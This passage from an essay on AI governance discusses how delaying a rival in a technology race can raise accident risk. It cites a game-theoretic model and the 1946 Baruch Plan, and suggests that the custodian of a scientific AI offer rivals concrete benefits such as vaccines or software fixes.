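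Delaying a rival can also be risky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, presents a mathematical model of two states racing to use a dangerous technology. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the technology until it catches up. A very hostile state that is only a little behind may take more risks, because it can still win if it neglects safety. Keeping such a rival a few months behind could therefore make an accident more likely. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a good reason for a custodian not to frighten its rivals more than necessary.

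A leading state can try to reassure its rivals by offering an agreement while its lead lasts. The United States tried this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of uranium and of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the 1968 nonproliferation treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

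The custodian of a scientific AI would have the most to offer its rivals while it was ahead, which is also when they would trust it least. It would probably have to give them something they could keep if the agreement failed, such as vaccines or fixes for their software.
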